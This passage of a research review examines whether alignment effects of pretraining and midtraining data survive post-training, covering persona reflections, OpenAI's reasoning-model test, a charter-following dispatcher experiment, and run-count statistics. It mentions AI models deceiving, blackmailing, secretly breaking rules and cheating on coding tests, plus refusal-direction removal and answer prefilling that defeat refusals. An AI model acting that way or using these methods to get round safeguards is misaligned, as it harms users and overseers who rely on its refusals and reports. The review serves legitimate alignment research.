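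Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples in the matched set from 0% to 60%. The arms with early reflections stayed ahead on ConstitutionEval and the dilemmas at every setting, and the safety share hardly affected these scores. Jailbreak resistance improved sharply once any safety examples were included, but raising their share above 5% added little. The researchers infer that pretraining determines value alignment. But all these mixtures used answers in the persona's voice, so the experiment shows that the subject of the prompts matters little for these two tests. The earlier comparison with ordinary answers showed that the style and content of the answers matter a great deal, at least for the dilemmas.

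The early arms' advantage, which matched SFT had brought out, was more durable than the models' refusals. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the models' weights, every arm lost its resistance to jailbreaks, but the early arms kept their lead on ConstitutionEval and the dilemmas. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples lowered those scores in all arms and again left the early arms ahead. It also raised attack success on direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data restored the earlier behaviour.

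### When matched post-training is a fair test

A researcher who writes SFT data to suit an intervention can easily credit pretraining with an effect that the SFT data would have had on any model. The first safeguard is to train both arms on both SFT sets, as Minder and colleagues did. Suppose, with invented figures, that the four assistants choose the risky action at these rates:

| | Ordinary SFT | Matched SFT |
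|---|---|---|
| Untreated arm | 60% | 50% |
| Treated arm | 58% | 35% |

Comparing the treated arm after matched SFT with the untreated arm after ordinary SFT gives an improvement of 25 points. Of this, 10 points come from the matched set, which helps the untreated arm by the same amount. Another 2 points come from pretraining under ordinary SFT. The remaining 13 points appear only when the two go together:

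$$(58-35)-(60-50) = 13$$

Only the last two parts are effects of pretraining, and the 13 points depend on the SFT set. If matching had helped the treated arm no more than the untreated arm, the matched set would just be better training data.

Even with all four assistants, the comparison can favour the treated arm. In Minder and colleagues' matched set, the answers cite articles of a constitution that the untreated model has never seen, so it has to learn both the citations and the character from the SFT data alone, about 76 million tokens of answers. The early arm had already trained on 2.7 billion tokens of reflections by the same writer, about 36 times as much, so part of its advantage may come from practice with this style of text. The late arm trained on the same reflections but behaved much like the untreated arm on the dilemmas, which suggests that practice alone isn't enough to produce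 the advantage. A second matched set with the same values but a different writer and no citations would test this further. If the early arm kept its lead, familiarity with the style would be an unlikely explanation.

Overlap between the SFT data and the test is a more serious problem. If the SFT data contains answers to the test questions, arms that learn from it at different speeds can score differently regardless of their values. This is less of a concern for the dilemmas than for ConstitutionEval, since Minder and colleagues targeted none of the dilemmas in training, whereas the constitution shaped both the SFT answers and the ConstitutionEval questions.

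They also avoided the overlap by removing every SFT example that cited a given article, training on the rest, and giving the model prompts that should lead it to cite that article. The untreated model never cited the missing articles. The early arm cited them 21% as often as it did after training on the full set. It cited four of the five articles tested at least some of the time, and the fifth was also rare in pretraining. SFT could have taught the model to cite articles in general, but not these ones. This is the best evidence in the study that SFT uncovered something from pretraining. However, the test only measured citations, and a model can cite a rule without acting on it.

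Whether matched SFT is a fair test also depends on the question. A company that controls both stages can write its SFT data to suit its pretraining, so it needs to know how well the combination works and whether the same SFT data would work as well without the pretraining change. A laboratory that releases an open base model has no control over what others do with it, so the relevant result is the one under an ordinary recipe. For that purpose, a persona that appears only after matched SFT has not survived in any useful sense.

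A pretraining intervention does not always need matched post-training data. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents kept a large advantage after a post-training recipe that was not designed for them, perhaps because the documents closely resemble the test. By contrast, Minder and colleagues' reflections comment on ordinary web pages, so the model has to apply the values to dilemmas itself. Researchers can find out whether an effect depends on matching by fixing the test questions and running the published recipe before writing any matched data.

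## Post-training choices that hide a pretraining effect

Running a published recipe first is also risky because the recipe may hide the effect under study. Two studies from 2026 show how easily this could happen. Both added documents in midtraining and then used post-training that differs from the SFT and DPO in the 6.9B study. Most of their models were larger than those in a typical pretraining experiment.

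### Reasoning training on an o4-mini-sized model

Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, which commercial developers now rely on heavily. In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of the Tice documents on a model trained with it. OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, and made three versions. One trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents from the 6.9B study (about 340 million tokens), one on the same number of misaligned documents, and one on neither.

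All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training because it might strengthen or interfere with the documents' effect, making the results harder to interpret. The finished models scored about the same on tests of science and programming.

| Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Two-option questions from the 6.9B study | Aligned documents best, no documents next, misaligned documents worst |
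| Seven chat tests, such as compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, deception and blackmail | Both versions with documents matched or beat the one without. On five tests they were about level with each other |
| Agent tests, such as secretly breaking rules or cheating on impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

On the two-option questions, all three versions chose the aligned action far more often than the 6.9B models had, and the gaps between the versions were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the questions drawn from textbooks, which resemble the documents slightly less.

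The chat tests gave two exceptions. The version with aligned documents behaved better in the blackmail scenario, and the version with misaligned documents behaved better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. OpenAI has no good explanation for the second result. It suggests that reading about AI misconduct, whether the documents are aligned or misaligned, may make models more attentive to the subject, so that reinforcement learning then teaches good conduct more efficiently. Li and colleagues gave a similar explanation for toxic text. The documents may instead have only made the models better at noticing an evaluation, which the team did not test.

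The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred million tokens of such documents, added late, will not reliably improve how a reasoning model behaves in chat or as an agent. It does not refute the 6.9B study's result, since the versions ranked in the same order on the same questions after very different post-training. It also did not test filtering or spreading the documents over the whole of pretraining. Its documents totaled fewer than the 500 million tokens that Tice and colleagues added in midtraining, and probably made up a much smaller share of the model's training.

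A flat result on the chat and agent tests may also have two explanations: reinforcement learning erased the documents' effect on the model's conduct, or the documents never had an effect there. Only in the first case did post-training hide an effect. OpenAI tracked the scores during reinforcement learning, and on every chat test except blackmail they rose by more than the documents had changed them. On the two-option questions, the version trained on misaligned documents improved at first and then got worse again. The improvement fits with reinforcement learning erasing the effect, but the later decline doesn't.

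### The dispatcher experiment

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) varied the post-training directly. It used an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews, so that no model would know its rules from pretraining. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. Others trained on documents about clerks who always pick the cheapest crew, and control models trained on ordinary text.

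The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. It trained on 190 million tokens of documents (47.5 million tokens repeated four times), mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. It then trained on 100 million tokens of Dolci Instruct's SFT data and on 8,192 examples of the clerk's task. In the ambiguous version of these examples, the charter's choice is also the cheapest, so the answers fit either motive. The test used voyages on which the two motives lead to choosing different crews.

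Each cell gives the percentage of choices that followed the charter, then the percentage that went to the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| None (control) | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Cheapest crew | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

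When the post-training examples were ambiguous, the charter model followed its midtrained motive about 90% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured the cheapest crew, that rate fell to 13%. The model's lead over the control shrank from 53 points to 8, leaving 15% of the gap when measured in percentage points and 38% in log-odds.

Baines and colleagues write that a 2% share of conflicting examples reversed the preference in both directions, but the model trained on cheapest-crew documents still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew. It led the control on that choice by 37 points both before the conflicting examples (92% against 55%) and after them (46% against 9%). In Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, the same lead fell from 37 points to 6.

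A few examples probably matter this much because the ambiguous ones give no information about the motive. Always picking the cheapest crew would give the right answer in all 8,192 examples, while following the charter would give the wrong answer in 164. Most of the benefit of midtraining also disappeared when the conflicting examples were balanced, with a tenth of all examples favouring the charter and a tenth favouring the cheapest crew.

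Baines and colleagues variously give the size of the conflicting data as 45,000 tokens, 80,000 tokens and, in an appendix, 180,000 tokens. They report the same number of examples throughout, each 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so the total should be between about 49,000 and 197,000 tokens. Only the smallest figure falls outside that range, by a small margin. All three overstate how much text the model learned from, because the loss is computed only on the clerk's answer, which is about 2% of each example. The model therefore trained on roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, twice each.

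All 8,192 examples demonstrated the tested task, so this result does not mean that any 2% of a general recipe can erase a pretraining effect. In Tülu 3's SFT mixture, 2% would be almost 19,000 examples, but few would be likely to resemble a given alignment test that closely.

Model size also mattered. After ambiguous examples, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 followed the charter 11% to 12% of the time whether it had trained on 1 million, 5 million or 50 million tokens of charter documents, compared with 9% to 12% for its controls. At 12 billion parameters, the effect appeared and grew with the number of charter tokens. The charter model followed the charter 18% of the time at 1 million tokens, compared with 21% for its control, and 65% of the time at 50 million, compared with 22%. Most small pretraining experiments use models closer to 4 billion parameters, so a null result in them may be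 due to model size as much as to the recipe.

Each condition had one training run, and the controls give a rough idea of the noise. Four control runs of Gemma 3 27B, which differed only in the amount of ordinary training text, followed the charter 26% to 43% of the time after ambiguous examples. Gaps of 10 or 15 points in that setting are therefore weak evidence.

The same group also repeated an earlier experiment in which a model was trained on documents explaining a set of rules for AI conduct before being fine-tuned on those rules. They used Qwen2.5 32B and measured how often it acted harmfully as an agent. With no conflicting examples, the rate was 6% with the documents and 44% without. With 2% conflicting examples, the rates rose to 31% and 65%, but the gap only narrowed from 38 points to 34. With 20% conflicting examples, the model trained on the documents was as harmful as the original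 model had been before any of this training.

### Safety examples in the SFT data

If the SFT data demonstrates the behaviour being tested, it can bring every arm to nearly the same rate. When all 8,192 examples showed clerks making the charter's choice where the two motives conflict, the GLM models followed the charter 98% of the time with charter documents in midtraining, 98% with none and 92% with cheapest-crew documents. From these rates alone, a researcher would conclude that midtraining had made almost no difference.

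Seven of the charter's rules can decide which crew gets a voyage, but two of them never decided the outcome in the SFT examples. On voyages decided by those two rules, the control followed the charter 19% of the time and the charter model 53%. SFT had closed the gap between the models on the other five rules, but a 34-point gap remained on these two. For Gemma 3 27B, the remaining gap was only 11 points (26% against 37%).

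Baines and colleagues find these figures disappointing, since a developer wants midtraining to cover the cases that post-training can't demonstrate. Much of the gap also depended on worked examples in the documents. In Gemma 3 12B, charter documents raised the rate of charter choices after post-training on ambiguous examples from 22% to 65%, but only to 37% when the documents described the rules without showing a clerk applying them.

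Safety examples can probably hide a pretraining effect on a refusal test. The Olmo 3 recipe that Tice and colleagues used has 150,000 safety examples among its 2.15 million SFT conversations (7%) and 26,000 among its 270,000 preference pairs (10%). The gap between their arms survived this training, probably because the safety examples are about misuse, which their test doesn't measure. When Zhang and colleagues planted a habit of complying with harmful requests, the safety data addressed it directly and the habit disappeared.

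The amount of safety data seems to matter less than what it covers. In the persona experiment, the share of safety examples hardly affected the pretraining arms' lead on the tests of values. OpenAI's experiment used no safety data, so such data cannot explain the small gaps there. A researcher can measure the effect of safety data by running the recipe on every arm with and without the safety examples, which Lambert and colleagues found easy to remove.

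### System prompts

A system prompt for helpful, honest and harmless answers instructs every arm to show the tested behaviour. In the 6.9B study, switching to this prompt from "AI assistant" narrowed the gap between the unfiltered and filtered arms. The gap also shrank in log-odds, from 0.42 to 0.27, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the narrowing. The log-odds gap for the aligned-documents arm did not change. The prompt therefore hid some of the effect of filtering and little or none of the effect of the added documents.

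This masking is likely to get worse as models get better at following instructions. On the same questions, GPT-5.2's choices almost entirely followed its prompt. Two arms that followed the prompt that closely would score the same, whatever their pretraining data contained.

Prompts are less useful for recovering a lost effect. When Baines and colleagues tested their 27B charter models, telling a model to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the charter by name, made no significant difference. Only including the full text of the rules raised the rate, and that may only show that the models can follow rules in the prompt.

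### Instruction data and preference data

SFT data can also determine a model's stance on topics that nobody meant the data to address. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At many points during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

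SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised Llama 3 3B's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction set, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and barely changed that of a neutral one. These shifts match the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones are supportive. Both datasets were compiled to teach instruction following rather than opinions.

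Models from both families shifted in the same direction when fine-tuned on the same data, which suggests that a shared SFT set can bring quite different base models to a similar stance. But Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data, so their work can't show how much of a pretraining gap SFT removes.

They then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and concluded that preference training barely changes values, but some of their figures only weakly support this. On UltraFeedback, SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model) raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, more than the 0.15 that Alpaca had added on immigration. DPO shifted values by at most 0.13 on the same data.

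The better and worse answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so the pairs carry little information about values. Results differed widely between algorithms when models were trained on 9,453 generated pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. With the supporting answer preferred, support on immigration shifted by 0.53 under DPO, 0.15 under SimPO and 0.00 under PPO, which penalizes the model for moving away from its reference.

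DPO moved the model furthest when SFT had already given it the preferred stance, and only partway toward that stance when the pairs contradicted SFT. Two arms that finish SFT with opposite leanings might therefore drift further apart when trained on the same pairs, although no one has tried this with matched arms. DPO's $\beta$ can also change the size of a gap. Bhatia and colleagues found more drift with larger values, even though a larger $\beta$ is supposed to keep the model closer to its reference. At the start of DPO, the push away from the reference is proportional to $\beta$, which may explain the extra drift in short runs.

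Refusal does not follow the pattern for opinions. The same UltraFeedback pairs lowered the refusal rate of Lu and colleagues' web arm by 32 points, so preference data with little contrast in values can still greatly change an alignment measure.

### Longer training and higher learning rates

Further SFT can weaken a midtrained behaviour even without contradicting it. For a second test, Baines and colleagues invented "Python 4", a version of the programming language with odd rules, such as a double semicolon at the end of every line. They midtrained models on documents about the language, then fine-tuned them on solutions that used four of its rules and didn't need four others. The table shows how often the models applied the four missing rules in problems that required them.

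| Model | Before fine-tuning on solutions | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Control models almost never used these rules, so the figures are close to the gap between midtrained and control models. Longer fine-tuning reduced this gap at every model size, and fastest in the smallest model. After 1,024 examples, a tenth of the Gemma 4 12B models' answers followed the rules, so a researcher who tested them only then might have missed how much midtraining had taught them.

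Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, report a similar loss of a trained value. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test, against 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. According to the abstract, this lead disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, but the list of contributions claims that the gains survive conventional fine-tuning, so the result is uncertain. The comparison was also uneven, since the documents supplied 5.1 million tokens and the pairs about 0.2 million.

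By contrast, the gaps in the 6.9B study lasted through benign fine-tuning. The most obvious difference is that Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as much synthetic text.

None of these studies compared arms while varying only the number of epochs or only the SFT learning rate. The dispatcher experiment suggests that the rate may matter, because it trained on task examples at $1\times10^{-4}$, ten times its midtraining rate. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since the higher one applied to a small set of added weights (LoRA) and the lower one to the whole model. Whether stronger post-training hides or creates a gap depends on where the gap comes from. In Lu and colleagues' DPO runs, a *lower* rate brought the final refusal rates of the two arms together, because the gap came from unequal damage and a gentler DPO stage damaged both arms less.

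### An added reinforcement learning stage

Baines and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same task. They needed a model that could already reason, so they took the weight changes from midtraining the Gemma 4 26B base model and added them to Google's finished assistant. After SFT on ambiguous examples, their text reports a 34-point lead for the charter model over the control, but their full results list 40% against 20%. After GRPO on the ambiguous task without written reasoning, the lead was 8 points, and all the models had come to prefer the cheapest crew by a small majority. With written reasoning, midtraining gave a moderate lead, which shrank slightly over 256 steps of GRPO.

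The way the two methods use ambiguous examples may explain the difference. SFT trains the model on supplied answers, while GRPO trains it on its own, so an assistant that starts out comparing prices will keep getting rewarded for it, and nothing pushes it to consult the charter. The control is also an imperfect match, because it was trained on fewer midtraining tokens than the charter model (50 million against 190 million).

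Other experiments do not support a general rule that reinforcement learning erases earlier effects. In Lu and colleagues' runs, arithmetic rewards widened a gap in refusal. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model with 100 billion tokens of extra midtraining solved 63.2% of a set of software-repair tasks after SFT, against 61.2% without it. After 20 steps of GRPO, the figures were 63.0% and 60.4%. The gap did not shrink, but it is a small gap in a skill, measured with one seed and a very short run. Baines and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study in which the benefits of training on documents about a constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

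Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and it does not extend the claim to other families of models. The finding doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT, which is the distinction that matters here. OpenAI's experiment is the closest of these to commercial reasoning training, and in it reinforcement learning changed the chat and agent scores more than the documents did. That result is the best evidence so far for the AI Futures Project's expectation, though it covers only one set of documents and one model.

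### Removed or only hidden

Post-training has removed an effect if no test can still separate the arms. If the arms score the same on the test in use but would differ on another, the effect is only hidden. Nobody can run every test, so the evidence that an effect was removed depends on how thoroughly the experimenters looked for a remaining difference.

One simple thing to try is varying how much the good choice costs. In the dispatcher test, the charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one on average, and Baines and colleagues also fixed this ratio at several values. After training on ambiguous examples, the charter models followed the charter at about the same rate at every ratio. After training with 2% conflicting examples, they followed it less as the ratio rose. The 13% in the main result is thus an average over different prices, and the remaining influence of midtraining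 is easier to see when the charter's crew costs little more than the cheapest. A researcher could do the same with alignment dilemmas by varying how much the AI system gives up when it behaves well.

Another way to find a hidden effect is to test situations that the post-training data did not cover, as the two missing charter rules did. For a refusal experiment, this means harmful requests of a kind absent from the recipe's safety examples. If the gap between models reappears there, post-training had only hidden it. If it doesn't, the pretraining change may never have affected behavior in those situations, so the base models need the same test.

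It also helps to test what a model says about a behaviour separately from what it does. The charter model trained on ambiguous examples and the one trained with 2% conflicting examples did almost equally well on a quiz about the charter. They recited its rules equally often and, when asked general questions, claimed to prefer rules over profit at similar rates. Yet one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. In the reinforcement learning runs with written reasoning, the charter model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Post-training left the knowledge intact but removed most of its influence on the choice. Someone who tested these models only in conversation would have concluded that the midtraining effect survived in full.

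*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises work showing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Two arms may therefore refuse equally often because they have learned the same opening. To test this, a researcher can write the first few words of a compliant answer and let each model continue. If one arm completes the harmful answer and the other refuses, SFT had hidden a difference between them.

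Further training can also uncover an effect. Benign fine-tuning did not reopen any gap in the 6.9B study, but a few examples of the behaviour itself are a more sensitive test, because a model that already leans towards the behaviour should learn it faster. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma may be an example. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured the charter, the model midtrained on 50 million tokens of charter documents followed the charter 26% of the time, compared with 11% for its control. Baines and colleagues write that midtraining did not affect this model at any dose, but that is true only of the runs with ambiguous examples. The difference comes from one run, and the smaller doses showed almost nothing, so it may be chance. If it is real, midtraining taught the small model something that ambiguous examples could not bring out.

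Finally, a researcher can compare the internal activations of two finished arms, which might reveal a pretraining difference that their answers don't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject from them. The method is untested on differences that were spread through pretraining and followed by a full post-training recipe, where the trace may be much weaker. A trace would also show only that the arms differ internally, so the researcher would still need a behavioural test to learn whether the difference can affect users.

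## How many runs and how many recipes a comparison needs

All these tests compare two arms to measure the effect of the pretraining data, but chance can also make the arms differ. Two base models pretrained on the same text with different seeds will differ, and so will two assistants post-trained from the same base model on the same examples in a different order. Most of the experiments described so far, including the 6.9B study, pretrained each arm only once, so they could not measure how much of a gap came from the particular pretraining run.

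### One recipe on 75 base models

Chang and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in October 2026, using the 1B models from *DataDecide* (2025). Each of its 25 corpora, a source of text with its own filtering and mixing, has three complete 1B runs that differ only in pretraining seed.

Chang and colleagues post-trained each of these 75 base models with the OLMo 2 1B recipe under two seeds, which produced 150 assistants. They measured how often each assistant failed to refuse each of 3,212 test prompts, then computed the correlation between these rates across prompts for every pair of assistants.

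Each rate comes from only 20 answers, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected the raw correlation $r$ for this:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two models' lists, which the researchers estimated by comparing one half of each model's answers with the other. If both reliabilities are 0.94, a raw correlation of 0.925 becomes 0.984 after correction.

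| What the two assistants have in common | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same base model, different post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same corpus, different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Different corpus and different pretraining run | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the corpus as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 corpora. On the main corpus, the drop from a new pretraining seed was no smaller in the smaller models (0.171 at 1B, 0.211 at 300M and 0.204 at 150M).

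An assistant's list of rates was distinctive enough to identify its base model. When the researchers matched each assistant from the second post-training seed to the most similar one from the first, they picked the right base model out of 75 every time. A similar test tried to identify the corpus for held-out base models and succeeded in 24 of 50 cases.

Giving both arms the same pretraining seed does not remove this variation. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model two more times with the same seed, data and starting weights. After post-training, the three versions correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that corpus than to the 0.985 for assistants that share a base model. In a separate test, runs with identical seeds and settings had different weights after the first training step. The researchers suspect the cause is a GPU operation that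 adds numbers in a varying order. Small differences like these grow over a long run.

### Extra base models and extra post-training seeds

These correlations describe *which* prompts an assistant fails to refuse. Most pretraining experiments instead compare average failure rates, and the corpus matters much more for those. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the average rate across the 150 assistants to the corpus, 32% to the base model within a corpus, and 19% to the post-training seed.

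If the corpus is the treatment under study, the other two parts are noise. Suppose an arm has $n$ base models and each goes through post-training with $m$ different seeds. In the same units, the variance of the arm's average is

$$V = \frac{32}{n} + \frac{19}{nm}$$

The first term shrinks only when the researcher adds base models. The second shrinks when the researcher adds either.

| Base models ($n$) | Post-training seeds for each ($m$) | Variance | Reduction |
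|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 51.0 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 36.8 | 28% |
| 4 | 1 | 12.8 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 9.2 | 82% |

The second and third rows both use four assistants, but using four base models reduces noise far more than post-training one base model with four seeds. The standard error (the square root of the variance) falls by 15% in the second row and by half in the third. With one base model, even an unlimited number of post-training seeds could cut the variance by only 37%.

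The split is uncertain because it is estimated from only 25 corpora. The 95% intervals are 12% to 70% for the corpus, 16% to 59% for the base model and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed. Depending on where the base-model and seed shares fall in their intervals, four post-training seeds would cut the variance by 12% to 52%. Four base models would cut it by 75% whatever the split, because both terms of the formula are divided by $n$.

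The split also changes with the measure. When Chang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second automatic judge, the shares became 23% for the corpus, 49% for the base model and 28% for the post-training seed. The researchers therefore do not firmly rank corpus against base model on harmful prompts. On harmless requests, the shares were 12%, 72% and 16%. All the models came from one family and one recipe, which did not use reinforcement learning. The corpora differ in source and filtering, and none targets the tested behaviour. Documents written to change that behaviour could have a much larger effect than the choice of web corpus, so the noise terms are more useful to other researchers than the corpus share.

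The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points between base models and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Sampling 20 answers per prompt added only 0.15 points of noise, so a larger test would hardly have helped. An average from a single assistant had a standard error of 3.4 points, about as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation between corpora. When the researchers ranked two corpora using one assistant from each, the order differed from the one given by averaging all six assistants per corpus in 23% of comparisons, and in 15% of those where the corpora were at least 2 points apart.

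The best use of a budget depends on what a base model costs. If $c_{\text{base}}$ is the cost of one pretraining run and $c_{\text{post}}$ the cost of one post-training run with its tests, the standard result for nested samples is that the variance for a given budget is lowest at

$$m^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{19}{32}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{base}}}{c_{\text{post}}}}$$

Chang and colleagues used 745 H200-hours to pretrain a 1B model and 32 to post-train and test an assistant. With those figures, $m^{*}$ is about 3.7, so a researcher who has to pretrain every model should use about four post-training seeds on each. With two pretraining runs per arm, going from one seed to four raises the compute per arm from about 1,550 to 1,750 H200-hours, or 12%, and cuts the variance by 28%. A researcher who downloads finished base models needs no pretraining compute and should use as many base models as possible, with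 one post-training seed each.

### How large a gap the runs can detect

A standard calculation converts this noise into a number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between single runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement-learning post-training, applies the calculation to a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. The table adds the same calculation for Chang and colleagues' 3.4 points, where a run means a new base model with its own post-training.

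| Size of gap | Runs per arm to detect it, $\sigma = 5$ | Runs per arm to detect it, $\sigma = 3.4$ | Runs per arm to rule it out, $\sigma = 3.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 points | 44 | 21 | 23 |
| 2 points | 99 | 47 | 51 |

The last column covers the claim that post-training erased a gap. This claim is common in this field, but a non-significant difference cannot support it. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend a method from drug regulation. The researcher chooses in advance a margin $\delta$ below which a difference would not matter, and claims equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

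Three base models per arm are too few to show that two arms differ by less than 5 points. The standard error of each arm's average is 2.0 points, so the standard error of the gap is $2.0\times\sqrt{2} = 2.8$ points. With so few runs, the 90% interval extends 2.13 standard errors, or 6 points, to each side. Even if the two arms scored the same, the interval would still include gaps of 5 points in either direction.

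Knopov and Shvai found the same problem in an earlier study of image classifiers by Knopov. The earlier study compared two training methods with two runs each and found them within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. With a margin of 0.01, two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence, and an 80% chance would have required twelve. Knopov and Shvai also warn that a small pilot can underestimate the noise, which makes the main experiment too small. In their tests, using the upper end of the pilot's confidence interval for the noise in the formula substantially reduced this error.

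### Giving every base model more than one recipe

More runs make an estimate more precise, but only for the recipe in use. To learn whether the gap depends on the recipe, a researcher can use a crossed design, in which every base model goes through two or more recipes. With two arms and two recipes, $A$ and $B$, there are four average rates. Let $Y_{1A}$ be the rate in the treated arm after recipe $A$, $Y_{0A}$ the rate in the control arm after the same recipe, and so on. The interaction between the intervention and the recipe is

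$$I = \left(Y_{1A} - Y_{0A}\right) - \left(Y_{1B} - Y_{0B}\right)$$

The first bracket is the gap under recipe $A$ and the second is the gap under recipe $B$. If $I$ is zero, the gap is the same under both. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gap is 10 points after a neutral recipe and 2 points after a safety-heavy one. The interaction is 8 points, and the average gap is 6, which is not the gap under either recipe. The 13 points in the earlier persona example were also an interaction, between an intervention and a matched SFT set. Like any change in the size of a gap, an interaction can vanish on another scale, so it is worth computing in log-odds too.

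Using the same base models for both recipes usually makes the estimate of the interaction more precise. If one base model happens to refuse more than its siblings after any post-training, its rates are higher under both recipes, and the excess cancels in the subtraction. In the units of the variance formula, with one seed per cell, the gap under a single recipe has a variance of $102/n$. The interaction has a variance of $76/n$ if base-model peculiarities carry over fully from one recipe to the other, and $204/n$ if they do not carry over at all, so its standard error is between 14% smaller and 41% larger than that of a single gap.

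One run in each of the four cells cannot separate an interaction from noise. Four results are just enough to compute the overall average, the effect of the intervention, the effect of the recipe and the interaction, which leaves no data for estimating the noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) had this problem with 16 configurations of a small model. The study first estimated the noise from the spread of the effects themselves and got a standard error of 0.0102 in units of loss. With repeated runs, the standard error of a two-seed average was only 0.0013. Without the repeats, the study could have dismissed real effects as noise.

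### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied where language models get their cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, an older Google model, whose finished assistants showed opposite biases on some tests. OLMo's instruction data was Tülu 2 (an earlier mixture from Ai2) and T5's was Flan. The researchers fine-tuned both models on both datasets with three seeds, a procedure they call cross-tuning, and measured 32 biases on a scale from −1 to 1.

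The two models trained on Flan would resemble each other if the instruction data determined the biases, and the two OLMo versions would if the base model did. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point and compared distances. When they grouped the models by base model, the average distance within a group was 11% shorter than between groups. Grouping by instruction data gave 4%, and random grouping gave 1%. On the tests where the original assistants had shown opposite biases, most of the swapped models kept the direction of their base model. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on Tülu 2 and on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

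This is evidence that a base model's tendencies can survive a change of instruction data, but its relevance to pretraining experiments is limited. OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in size, architecture, developer and pretraining text, and a contrast that large should survive post-training more easily than one between two arms that differ in 1% of their documents. The study also had only one pretraining run of each model, so it could not separate the effect of the pretraining data from variation between runs.

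To save compute, Itzhak and colleagues also used lighter fine-tuning than the original recipes, with LoRA and a Flan dataset cut from 15 million examples to 350,000. The biases averaged over their seeds correlated only moderately with those of the original assistants, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

### Swapping the safety data

Chang and colleagues made a more targeted change, replacing the 110,800 safety examples in their SFT mixture with the same number from five other public sources. The new set had as many refusals of harmful requests as Tülu 3's but, unlike Tülu 3's, had no refusals of harmless ones. The other 755,338 examples and the DPO stage stayed the same. They post-trained nine of the 1B base models this way, three from each of three corpora.

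The pretraining run mattered about as much with the new safety data as with Tülu 3's. On the main corpus, with the new data, two assistants from the same base model correlated at 0.966, and two from different pretraining runs at 0.788. The difference was 0.178, compared with 0.175 under Tülu 3's data.

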